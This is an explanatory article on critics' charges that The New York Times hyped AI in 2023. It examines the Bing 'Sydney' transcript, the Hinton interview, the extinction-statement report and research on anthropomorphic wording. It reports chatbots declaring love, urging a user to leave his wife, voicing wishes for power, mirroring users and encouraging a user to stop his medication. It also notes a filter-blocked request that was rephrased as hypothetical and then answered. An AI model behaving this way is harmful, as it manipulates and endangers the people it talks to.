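# Criticism of The New York Times' 2023 coverage of AI risk as hype

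## What did the Times publish, and who objected?

In 2023 The New York Times published several prominent articles about chatbots and the dangers of artificial intelligence, and a number of AI ethics researchers and other skeptics criticized them as hype. These critics use "AI hype" to mean claims about AI's abilities, promise or danger that go beyond the evidence. The definition includes danger because several of the critics hold that a warning of human extinction makes the technology look about as impressive as a sales pitch does. Some of their complaints were aimed instead at the press in general, the companies that build chatbots or the scientists whom reporters quote.

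Three pieces drew most of the criticism. On February 16, 2023, the technology columnist Kevin Roose published a column about his conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, together with the transcript. The chatbot, which Roose called by its internal code name, Sydney, had generated messages declaring its love for him and urging him to leave his wife. An interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI who had just left Google, ran on the front page on May 2 under the headline "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create," according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). On May 30, Roose reported on the extinction statement, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear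 war." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same dispute had already taken place in 2022 over a different Times piece. It stemmed from an academic argument about whether the text a chatbot produces means anything.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Engineers start with a neural network, which is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. They run text from web pages, books and other sources through it, hide a word, and have the formula assign a probability to each candidate. Then they adjust the numbers slightly so that the hidden word would have scored higher. After an immense number of these corrections, the numbers encode detailed statistics about which words and phrases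 appear together.

To reply, a chatbot repeats the same prediction step. The program takes the user's message, computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment), picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers. Companies also train chatbots further on sample dialogues and human ratings, since a program that only continues text may well follow a question with another question.

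The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* complains that newspapers like to say AI "predicts the next word" because the line sounds technically sophisticated and, if true, would be a reason to dismiss whatever Silicon Valley claims.

### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, has made the best-known case that such a system cannot understand what it produces. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) separate the form of language (marks on a page, sounds, bytes) from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression in a language (E) with the communicative intents (I) it can evoke, meaning the things speakers want to get across. Understanding someone is getting from the expression to the intent. The intents concern something outside language, such as the window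 in "Open the window!" A model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so they argue that it cannot learn how the two are paired, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Its replies work at first because A supplies their meaning. Small talk goes fine. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send on similar occasions. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks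 for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Their example has not held up as a forecast, since today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This hurts their argument less than one might expect, because the argument rests mostly on defining meaning as a link to something outside the text. Under that definition, a good answer may show only that the task did not need the link. Bender and Koller had already argued roughly this about translation. They granted that a program would seem to contradict them if it learned to translate from unmatched texts in two languages and did it as well as one that had studied matched translations. But they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, so it is fair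 to ask what result would count against their view.

The argument covers only systems that learn from form, a limit that people who retell it tend to omit. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code that comes with tests listing inputs and expected outputs. A chatbot that has learned from images or human ratings arguably falls partly outside the argument.

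A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) Much of the paper concerns bias in training data and the costs of ever larger models, but its account of how people read bears on journalism. To make sense of any sentence, people automatically form a rough picture of what whoever produced it knows, wants and has in common with them. They do this with machine text too, so fluent output seems to come from someone. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that people are easily "fooled into thinking that the computer says something."

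The paper describes a case where fluent machine translation caused harm. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent and gave no sign of a mistake. The example assumes only that readers trust fluent text, so it holds regardless of one's view of the octopus argument.

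### Manning's disagreement

Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford, rejects the premise that words must refer to things in the world to have meaning. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, credits models such as GPT-3 with providing "a powerful universal language understanding and generation base," vocabulary that Bender objects to. When Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York magazine profile of Bender, put the octopus argument to him, Manning called the requirement of reference a "narrow position" and asked for "a broader sense of meaning." He relies on distributional semantics, an older idea that a word's meaning lies in the contexts where it appears. On that view, a program that tracks the contexts of "coconut" across billions of words has learned at least some of what "coconut" means. Piantadosi and Hill (2022),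 in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a related position, that meaning can come from how concepts relate to one another.

Bender and Manning debated this in person on a conference panel in July 2022. Bender said that children learn language in their relationships with caregivers, while Manning said their learning is "self-supervised," much like a model's. An experiment cited in the octopus paper supports Bender's view. In it, English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television. The experiment shows how infants learn, but not whether some other kind of learner could manage with text.

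Weil also notes that Manning is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, while Bender has no financial stake. That interest is relevant, but it does not make his argument wrong. Asked to define meaning, Manning answered, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." The question was still open in 2025, when the Computer History Museum staged *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a debate between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of a 2023 paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. A critic who faults a reporter for writing that a chatbot "understands" is therefore taking a side in a scholarly dispute, rather than correcting a plain factual error.

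### Who the critics are

Bender and Timnit Gebru come up most often. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she refused to take her name off the parrot paper unless Google met her conditions. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do AI research independently of large technology companies and military funders. Its director of research is Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies the data behind AI systems and the people who work on that data. Dylan Baker also works there. Hanna and Bender host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a humorous podcast that critiques inflated claims about AI. In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, Bender told Hendrix (2023) that a journalist had once remarked to her that plenty of people are paid to produce AI hype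 and nobody is paid to combat it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, does not belong to this circle. He has long shared its members' doubts that language models are as capable as their makers suggest, but he also worries about what the models could do to society, so he is less impatient with talk of large future risks. The Times had quoted him for years. Bender and Koller took their example of experts speaking carefully to the press from a 2018 Times article, in which Marcus said that AI systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose." Two years after they used that example, Bender was citing the Times as an example of how to get AI wrong.

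### The 2022 dispute

The Times Magazine published Steven Johnson's article "A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" on April 15, 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Johnson opened with a guess-the-missing-word game to show how GPT-3 worked, and told the story of OpenAI's founding, starting with a private dinner in Silicon Valley in 2015. He also described the parrot critique, quoted Marcus, and worried that a few giant companies would end up controlling the technology.

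Bender answered two days later with a long post titled "Resist the Urge to be Impressed." In *Media*, her running list of press appearances, she still files the article among pieces that quoted her and got the overall story wrong.

Gebru made her complaint in *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin published by The Markup. She said that researchers who uncover harms have very little money, and then a popular outlet sends a journalist to talk to senior executives at AI startups, and the framing becomes "look at this magical thing." She said Johnson's article treated language models as "some magical intelligent being rather than an artifact created by humans." In her view, the press is supposed to check power, but this article added to the power that Silicon Valley already had.

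Gebru's other comments to The Markup explain why she minded so much. She thinks that describing a program as if it had a mind lets its makers give up their responsibility to build a safe product. She had also lost faith in changing companies from within. However many papers she wrote about better practice, she said, "it's just not going to happen." She wanted a law that would make companies prove they had tested their systems for harm. Having given up on internal reform, she had to rely on outside pressure, and newspapers are a large part of that.

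Johnson replied on Twitter that taking large language models seriously is "not just 'AI hype.'" He was soon proved right about the subject's importance, when a million people signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days. But his reply didn't address Gebru's objections to his choice of interviewees and tone of wonder. An article can take its subject seriously and quote critics, as this one did, but still rely too much on the people selling the technology and take its overall framing from executives. Her description is unfair in one respect, because the article was not simply an advertisement; Johnson included the parrot critique and worried about corporate control.

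### Four separate charges

The same exchange happened again in 2023, with more people and more complaints. There were four main complaints, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Critics accused the Times of anthropomorphism, or describing a chatbot as if it had human thoughts, feelings or wishes. The charge is mainly about Roose's Bing column, which Weil uses as the example of what Bender calls "imagining the mind behind it."

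They also accused reporters of repeating the industry's story. This was Gebru's complaint about Johnson, and in 2023 it covered warnings as well as promises. In a thread on Mastodon, Bender called "AI doomerism" a form of hype, because software that could take over the world would have to be amazing. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. She told journalists in general, without mentioning the Times, not to take such claims at face value from doomers or boosters. This charge depends on whom an article quotes and whether it tells readers what those people stand to gain.

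Critics also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, their term for damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest and exploited labor. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), the page for an event held a month after the Bing column, says such harms are "only accelerating" and mentions exploited workers who filter hateful content. Much of this criticism is aimed at the companies and scientists issuing the warnings. To apply it to a newspaper, one would have to show that coverage of extinction risk reduced attention to present harms, and reading a single article cannot establish that.

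Finally, critics said the coverage overstated what AI can do. This group includes Marcus and the octopus paper, although Bender and Koller partly blame their own field, whose loose use of words like "understand" feeds hype in the popular press. This criticism depends on the date more than the others do, because a claim that went beyond the evidence in February 2023 may be accurate for a later model.

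## Did the Bing column treat a chatbot as a mind?

In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote "I know that Sydney is not sentient" and explained that such programs guess which answer suits the context. But he also described the chatbot as if it had a mind. He compared it to "a moody, manic-depressive teenager" stuck in a search engine against its will, and wrote of it confessing, fixating and not taking bad news well. The Times published the whole conversation, so anyone can check where the apparent feelings came from.

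### What Roose typed

The conversation took place on the evening of February 14, 2023, when only a small group of testers could use the new Bing, and it lasted more than two hours. The early replies were bland. In answer to Roose's questions, the chatbot said that it felt good about its rules, didn't wish it could change any of them, and didn't have a lot of anxiety. Roose then asked "what stresses you out?", which presumed that it felt stress. The reply began with "Not much" but went on to describe some stress, prefaced with "if I had to name something."

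Roose next asked what Bing's "shadow self" was like, using Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people repress. The reply summarized Jung from web search results, expressed doubt ("I'm just a chat mode"), and then suggested that the shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or wished it could change its rules. Both ideas came from Roose's earlier questions, and the second contradicted an answer he had already received.

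Roose repeated those two wishes back, told the chatbot to "try to tap into that feeling," and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible." The chatbot complied, but first warned, "this is not the real me. This is just an experiment." It then added a condition, "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this," and only afterward produced the lines about being tired of the chatbox and wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

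The Times ran the transcript as a separate piece and put "I want to be alive" in its headline. The first version was "Bing's AI Chat Reveals Its Feelings: 'I Want to Be Alive,'" according to James Vincent (2023), in *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*, an essay for The Verge. The Times later cut "Reveals Its Feelings," and was right to, since the phrase stated as fact what Roose denied in the column. The shorter headline still left out the "if," the warning and the request that had produced the line. Roose kept the "if" in the column but was less careful in his introduction to the transcript. There he wrote that the conversation "revealed" that the chatbot "identifies not as Bing but as Sydney," although he had typed the name Sydney himself in his third message.

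The violent material came about in a similar way. Roose asked for destructive acts that the shadow self might enjoy. The chatbot produced a list, which Microsoft's safety filter deleted, so he asked again, stressing that the scenario was hypothetical, and got a list that stayed up. When the replies included requests to change the topic, he wrote "i'm asking you, as a friend, to keep going." Later he suggested that the chatbot's makers feared it would "become too powerful and betray them," and the next reply repeated his sentence almost word for word. These replies are almost no evidence of hidden desires, because the chatbot is a program that continues text and it was continuing his.

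### The declaration of love

The criticism that Roose got what he asked for applies much less well to the love messages, which take up most of the second half of the conversation. Roose hadn't mentioned love, and he wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere," which is nearly right. Just before it, a reply ended with a question about whether he trusted and liked the chatbot, and he typed "i trust you and i like you!" The next reply offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He chose a secret, "something you've never told anyone," so he had prompted a confession without choosing its subject. The confession was that Bing was really Sydney, "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex," and in love with him. The claim about Codex seems to have been wrong too, since Roose later wrote that the engine was an early version of GPT-4.

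Whatever one thinks of Roose's earlier questions, he then tried to change the subject, and the chatbot kept returning to love. He asked about the responsibilities of working in a search engine, then movies, then programming languages. The reply on programming languages listed Python, C++ and Java, then moved on to "the language of love." When he wrote that he was happily married, the replies contradicted him and called his Valentine's Day dinner boring.

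The transcript supports the column's ending less well than Roose made it sound. He asked for help buying a rake and got ordinary advice about handles and tines, but he wrote that Sydney "still wouldn't drop its previous quest." In the transcript, the rake advice contains nothing about love. Roose thanked Sydney by name, and the chatbot then asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He typed "no, but i get the feeling you do," a line he left out of the column, and the chatbot then returned to the subject of love.

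Three days after the column ran, the digital historian Ben Schmidt gave what is probably the best explanation of Sydney's persistence. *You've never talked to a language model* (Schmidt, 2023) argues that there is nobody there to talk to. The model predicts the whole conversation, including the human's lines, and the software prints only the chatbot's share. Schmidt compares the model to a chess engine, which would keep playing if someone turned the board around mid-game. The model therefore generates a character, and Sydney is real in the way Hamlet is. A character who confesses a secret love doesn't drop it in the next scene, so the most likely continuation is more declarations of love.

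Schmidt says he doesn't fully understand how these models work, and nobody has tested his interpretation on this conversation, but it fits the transcript well. Many replies end with the same three questions ("Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"), as one would expect from a program extending a pattern in its own earlier output. The exchange about the rake also fits, because shopping advice is a different kind of text with no lovesick character in it. In a later column, Roose recalled readers sending him screenshots of other chatbots that gave hostile replies when his name came up. A version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, produced a rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose took this to mean that the chatbots saw him as a threat. More likely, the models had learned from a great deal of writing that described him as the man who got Sydney shut down.

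Schmidt's account also partly defends Roose. Schmidt accepts people saying that a chatbot thinks or wants things, much as they say that Mr. Darcy proposes marriage. On that view, "Sydney wanted me to leave my wife" is as acceptable as a sentence in a plot summary. But readers of a novel know it is fiction, while many Times readers in February 2023 had never used a chatbot and may have taken the sentence literally.

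### What the critics objected to

Vincent took his title from an experiment in which researchers put an animal in front of a mirror to see whether it recognizes itself. He argued that chatbots reflect human writing, including a lot of science fiction about machines that become conscious, and that clever people were mistaking the reflection for another creature. He knew that Roose had denied Sydney was sentient, as had Ben Thompson, who writes the Stratechery newsletter and described feeling he had "crossed the Rubicon." Vincent objected to the "but" that followed each denial. After his denial, Roose described "a foreboding feeling that A.I. had crossed a threshold," which is what a reader is likely to remember.

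He had good evidence for his claim that Bing mirrors its users. Microsoft had said that Bing tries to "respond or reflect in the tone" of the user's requests, and researchers at Anthropic had found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer. Mirroring explains Bing's messages about a shadow self better than it explains the love messages, in which Bing repeatedly contradicted Roose.

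The following week, the technology publication Pirate Wires used the same image more rudely, writing that Roose was "making scary faces in a mirror." Its more serious complaint was that he never told readers how the chatbot worked. He did explain this in the column, but not in the transcript or its introduction, which many people presumably read without the column. Pirate Wires also claimed, without evidence, that Bing was "googling itself" when it produced the answer about stress. Some of Bing's replies refer to a web search, but that one doesn't. Language that attributes beliefs to a chatbot is evidently hard to avoid, since even this article, written to mock it, says the chatbot gave scary answers "because it believes (correctly, by the way)" that Roose wanted them.

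Bender's objection goes further, to who made the illusion. She told Weil that one can respond to the dialogue as if there were an agent inside with ill will, which she called the "Terminator fantasy version," or notice that the technology strongly encourages people to imagine such an agent and ask why a company built it that way. Roose's column does some of both. His judgment that the product was "not ready for human contact" is about Microsoft's decision to release it. But he mostly pursued Sydney's motives, and he didn't pursue the design question of why Sydney overused emojis, writing only that it did so "for reasons I don't understand." He had interviewed Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and could have asked him why a search engine needed a first-person voice and a blushing face.

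In Popular Science's *No, the AI chatbots (still) aren't sentient* (2023), two researchers criticized the press in general, without naming Roose or the Times. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society said the attention economy tempts journalists to suggest that a general intelligence lies behind these tools, and she advised readers to "think of autocomplete." Jared Holt, who studies extremism and disinformation, compared coverage by some of the largest news organizations to drivers slowing down to look at a wreck. He thought reporters should be scrutinizing companies selling products with serious flaws.

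Holt's complaint is a little harsh on Roose, who had exposed a serious flaw. He disclosed that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone," told readers that it could talk about hacking but not do it, and published the evidence that his critics then used against him. Scott told him that such conversations were "impossible to discover in the lab" and that Microsoft might try limiting their length. Microsoft evidently disagreed with Pirate Wires' conclusion that "Bing worked." The day after the column appeared, the company capped chats at five turns a session and 50 a day.

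At least one critic did not read the column closely. Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* describes Roose as the guy who "thought" that Bing fell in love with him, but Roose did not think that.

The Times still covered the story repeatedly on its podcasts. Roose appeared on The Daily twice that week, and The Daily's *Sunday Special* (2023) then reran an episode of his own podcast, Hard Fork, on the same subject. Hard Fork returned to the argument on February 24 in The New York Times' *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit's C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023). The program notes begin "Bing AI isn't sentient. But it's more than glorified autocomplete." That is a fair reply to Burrell, but not to Vincent or Bender, since a program can be far more capable than autocomplete and still have no feelings to reveal. In July 2025 the show played voice notes from its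 critics, including the technology writer Brian Merchant. By then, as Long (2025) heard them, they were complaining about boosterism and the hosts' confidence that general AI was close.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Bender made the point again three years later in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), which objects to words that give a system thoughts or feelings, present it as the one doing things, or make it a party to a conversation. Bender and Inie call humanlike framing "misleading at best, deadly at worst," and say it promotes misplaced trust. They say a user doesn't "ask" a chatbot anything, and it doesn't "tell" the user anything. They want writers to describe what people use a system to do, and to call it "good for" a task instead of "good at" it. Almost every paragraph of Roose's account of the evening breaks these rules.

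*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which Bender co-wrote, gives only limited support to the claim that humanlike language makes people trust AI products more. In the experiment, 954 people read short pitches for pairs of invented products, such as two legal advice tools, and picked the product they would trust more. One pitch in each pair used humanlike language and the other avoided it. People chose the humanlike description 51 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, though they did prefer it for personal assistants and recommendation systems. Because the test forced a choice, and some participants said they were picking the lesser of two evils, it can't show whether humanlike wording raises trust in AI products generally.

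Reading a longer text had no greater effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of edited articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with lines such as "nobody fully understands how they think," and half read the same content in plain terms. Before and after reading, participants gave their views on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers analyzed 815 responses. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favored no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

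Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that humanlike language in policy shifts perceived agency away from developers. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that such language lets big technology companies control the narrative about regulation. But Hou and colleagues found no sign that it changed whom ordinary readers held responsible, at least in one sitting.

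Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and they did become much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result on safety testing is less reliable because the questions before and after were different and everyone got them in the same order. There was no clear change in whether participants expected humans to lose control.

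Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading, and that a single session can't detect this. Still, if their result applies to a newspaper column, the choice of verbs matters less than the critics supposed. The news that a chatbot had frightened an experienced technology columnist was more likely to affect a Times reader in 2023 than the use of "told me" instead of "generated."

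### People who came to believe their chatbots

Neither experiment had people use a chatbot, and the serious harm has appeared among people who do. That harm had precedents. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled that a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." In the same week as Roose's column, users of the companion app Replika were grieving because the company had switched off its erotic role-play.

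In June 2025 Kashmir Hill reported in the Times on people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed delusions. Eugene Torres, an accountant, had used it for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and he stopped taking his anti-anxiety medication on the chatbot's instructions. Bender and Inie cite cases of "AI" psychosis and disastrous attempts at therapy. They also mention a link between romantic chatbot use and depression, although lonely or depressed people may be more likely to seek out such conversations. The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* notes that plaintiffs have sued several AI companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, claiming that chatbots contributed to suicides and self-harm.

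Both sides can claim to have predicted this. Bender had warned that people would imagine a mind behind the text. Roose wrote in the column that he now worried less about factual errors than about chatbots learning to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways." His concern has held up better than the dismissal by Pirate Wires, which called being harassed by a search tool "not a legitimate concern." The Popular Science article presented talk of chatbot personalities as a distraction from more immediate dangers, but for the people in Hill's reporting, the apparent personality was the immediate danger. The article did allow that some users might become attached.

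The evidence on the cause favors Bender's second reading. Torres seems to have been misled by a product over hours of use, not by a newspaper's choice of verbs. His chatbot also behaved more like the obliging Sydney in the first half of the transcript, which took up a leading question and built on it, than the lovesick Sydney in the second half. Roose knew what he was doing when he asked about the shadow self, but someone who asks such a question sincerely gets the same kind of answer.

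By February 2024, Roose had moved away from his warning. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, but regretted that the backlash had made chatbots so dull. He wondered whether people would be better off with "a little more humanity in our chatbots." He thought the more interesting work was happening at smaller companies that had built successful businesses on chatbots with personality, such as Replika and Character.AI.

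## Did the extinction coverage repeat the industry's story and crowd out present harms?

In late May 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported the extinction statement on the day the Center for AI Safety released it. Critics said such coverage repeated a story that suited AI companies and drew attention away from people whom AI systems were already hurting. Readers can check much of the first criticism against the article itself, but checking the second requires evidence of what readers, editors and lawmakers did afterward.

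### The May 30 report

The roughly 900-word article opens with "industry leaders" warning about technology "they were building," and it lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before any scientist. It then names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. Roose noted that LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, hadn't signed, but he didn't give LeCun's reasons.

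Roose quoted only two people directly. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried in private. The last quote was from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Roose also gave two paragraphs to Altman's policy ideas, including an international safety agency and government licenses for makers of the largest models.

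Roose gave skeptics two sentences, totaling 37 words. He wrote that "some skeptics," none of whom he named, thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about problems "such as biased and incorrect responses." The next paragraph, which begins "But others have argued," is twice as long.

Roose barely mentions present harms. He brings up bias only in that one phrase, and he treats misinformation and the loss of "millions of white-collar jobs" as things that might happen soon. He doesn't mention wrongful arrests, or the content moderators in Kenya who, according to Rolling Stone India, watched videos of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT, some for as little as $1.32 an hour.

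Roose showed some skepticism. He remarked that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" how a catastrophe would happen, and that the executives were in the "unusual position" of warning about a technology they were racing to build. He also described how the statement had passed from a few prominent experts to employees at the labs. Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, which faulted the press in general for "credulous coverage" that week, complained that no outlet had fully uncovered the statement's origins, though Roose had at least made a start. But he didn't ask what the companies might gain from warning about their own technology, such as a license requirement that could keep smaller competitors out.

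Most critics of the statement didn't mention the Times, but Beatrice Dias did. In a caption in her essay for Flux, she accuses the paper of directing attention toward "a hypothetical future AI apocalypse" instead of the oppression that AI already entrenches. She asks whether people were worried about all of humanity or had only begun to care "now that white-collar and elite livelihoods and lives are at stake." That criticism is fair, since the only jobs the Times article mentioned were white-collar. She also says that such reports leave out Joy Buolamwini, who exposed racial bias in facial recognition, and scarcely cite Gebru. Roose mentioned neither. Dias wants journalists to set AI within the history of colonialism and racism, which is a lot to ask of a same-day report on a one-sentence statement. But Roose could easily have quoted one named critic, as Popular Science did the same week.

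### The Hinton interview

Four weeks earlier, the Times reporter Cade Metz had interviewed Hinton at his home in Toronto. The article is a profile, so nearly all the quotes are Hinton's. The only other person Metz quoted was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in a short statement about the company's "responsible approach." Metz gave one sentence to the many experts, including Hinton's students and colleagues, who called the threat to humanity hypothetical.

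Metz put the dangers in roughly the order the critics would have wanted. He started with misinformation, which AI could already spread, then moved to jobs, and only then to a risk to humanity "somewhere down the line." Hinton's immediate concern was a flood of fake photos, videos and text. When CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* complained that the public was getting a science-fiction version of the story, it cited some of the follow-up coverage as an example, rather than the interview itself.

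Hinton's message was also inconvenient for the industry. He had quit his job before giving it, he partly regretted his life's work, and he said companies shouldn't scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it."

The weakest passage is about Google. Hinton said that until the previous year the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology, and Metz did not challenge this. Nor did he mention that Gebru had left Google less than three years before in the dispute over the parrot paper, or that Dean, then head of AI at Google, had said the paper "ignored too much relevant research." Hinton, by contrast, complained on Twitter that Metz had wrongly implied he left in order to criticize Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

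Rolling Stone India asked what would have changed if people had listened to Gebru and other women who had spent years warning about AI. Their evidence came from existing systems. Gebru and Buolamwini had found that facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for white men. Detroit faced three lawsuits over wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. One plaintiff, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours.

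Hinton told the magazine that he had kept quiet about Gebru's departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. He still thought that machines much smarter than humans were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination," but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently." So he and Gebru disagree about how large the risks are. A reporter can't settle that disagreement, but Metz could have told readers it existed. Ordinary news judgment probably explains some of the imbalance in attention, since a famous insider who changes his mind makes a better story than a critic who has been right for years about something less spectacular.

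### Warnings as marketing

The argument that warnings of doom serve the companies starts from Bender's point that doomerism is a form of hype. The argument goes that the warnings make executives look responsible and best placed to advise on the rules, and that rules about future machines restrict them less than rules about the products they sell now. A week after the statement, CJR's *Q&A* (2023) summarized the core of the argument, saying the leaders were hyping the threat to sound "all-powerful, yet also responsible in their wielding of that power."

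In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of DAIR called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias, and that "we should make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask." In the cartoon, the monster is usually a person with something to gain. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender criticized AI firms, the statement and the "pseudoscientific research reports" of corporate labs, and urged policymakers to rely on better scholarship.

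All of these criticisms targeted the people issuing warnings. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff came closer to criticizing the press when he told readers that a mixture of hype, ill will, marketing and paranoia was driving AI coverage, but he too was mostly talking about the signatories. He wrote that they were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", although he told Popular Science that most of them meant well. Applied to the Times, the argument is that a reporter who passes on a warning without asking who profits from it helps the companies, and the May 30 report is open to that charge.

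Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. That answers the complaint about distraction but doesn't address motive. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, did address it in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME. They wrote that more than 100 AI professors had signed and that most signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies wrote the statement. The critics missed that Roose's headline and opening sentence in the Times credited the warning to "industry leaders," which made it look more like the industry's own story than it was.

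The reply doesn't rule out that the executives who signed benefited. If anything, a company's warning is more persuasive with a hundred professors behind it. Hanna and Bender also argue that some academic groups get disproportionate funding from industry, but they don't show that this was true of the signatories.

A bigger difficulty is that the industry had no single story. LeCun's employer, Meta, was among the companies playing down extinction. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges, as the critics had. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, had said much the same in June. Critics who distrust a company's warnings because they serve its interests have the same reason to distrust its reassurances.

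Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, thinks reporters missed a different interest behind the warnings. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces them to two overlapping movements: rationality, which grew up around online forums about clear thinking, and effective altruism, which tries to find where charity does the most good. Both had wealthy backers, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Roose described the Center for AI Safety only as "a nonprofit organization," so his readers couldn't judge that interest for themselves. Weiss-Blatt's account is hard to reconcile with Bender's, because the people she describes want to pause or stop the companies' work. She also suggests a simpler reason for the volume of alarming coverage, which is that it attracts readers. A Guardian writer reported that his paper's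 article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on the best case.

### The argument in 2026

Critics still make the marketing argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his account, AI executives instead changed the subject to future catastrophe, just as European politicians were negotiating a law about discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. He doubts that the executives secretly agreed to do this and thinks it more likely that they saw the story was working and kept promoting it. He wrongly attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but didn't publish it.

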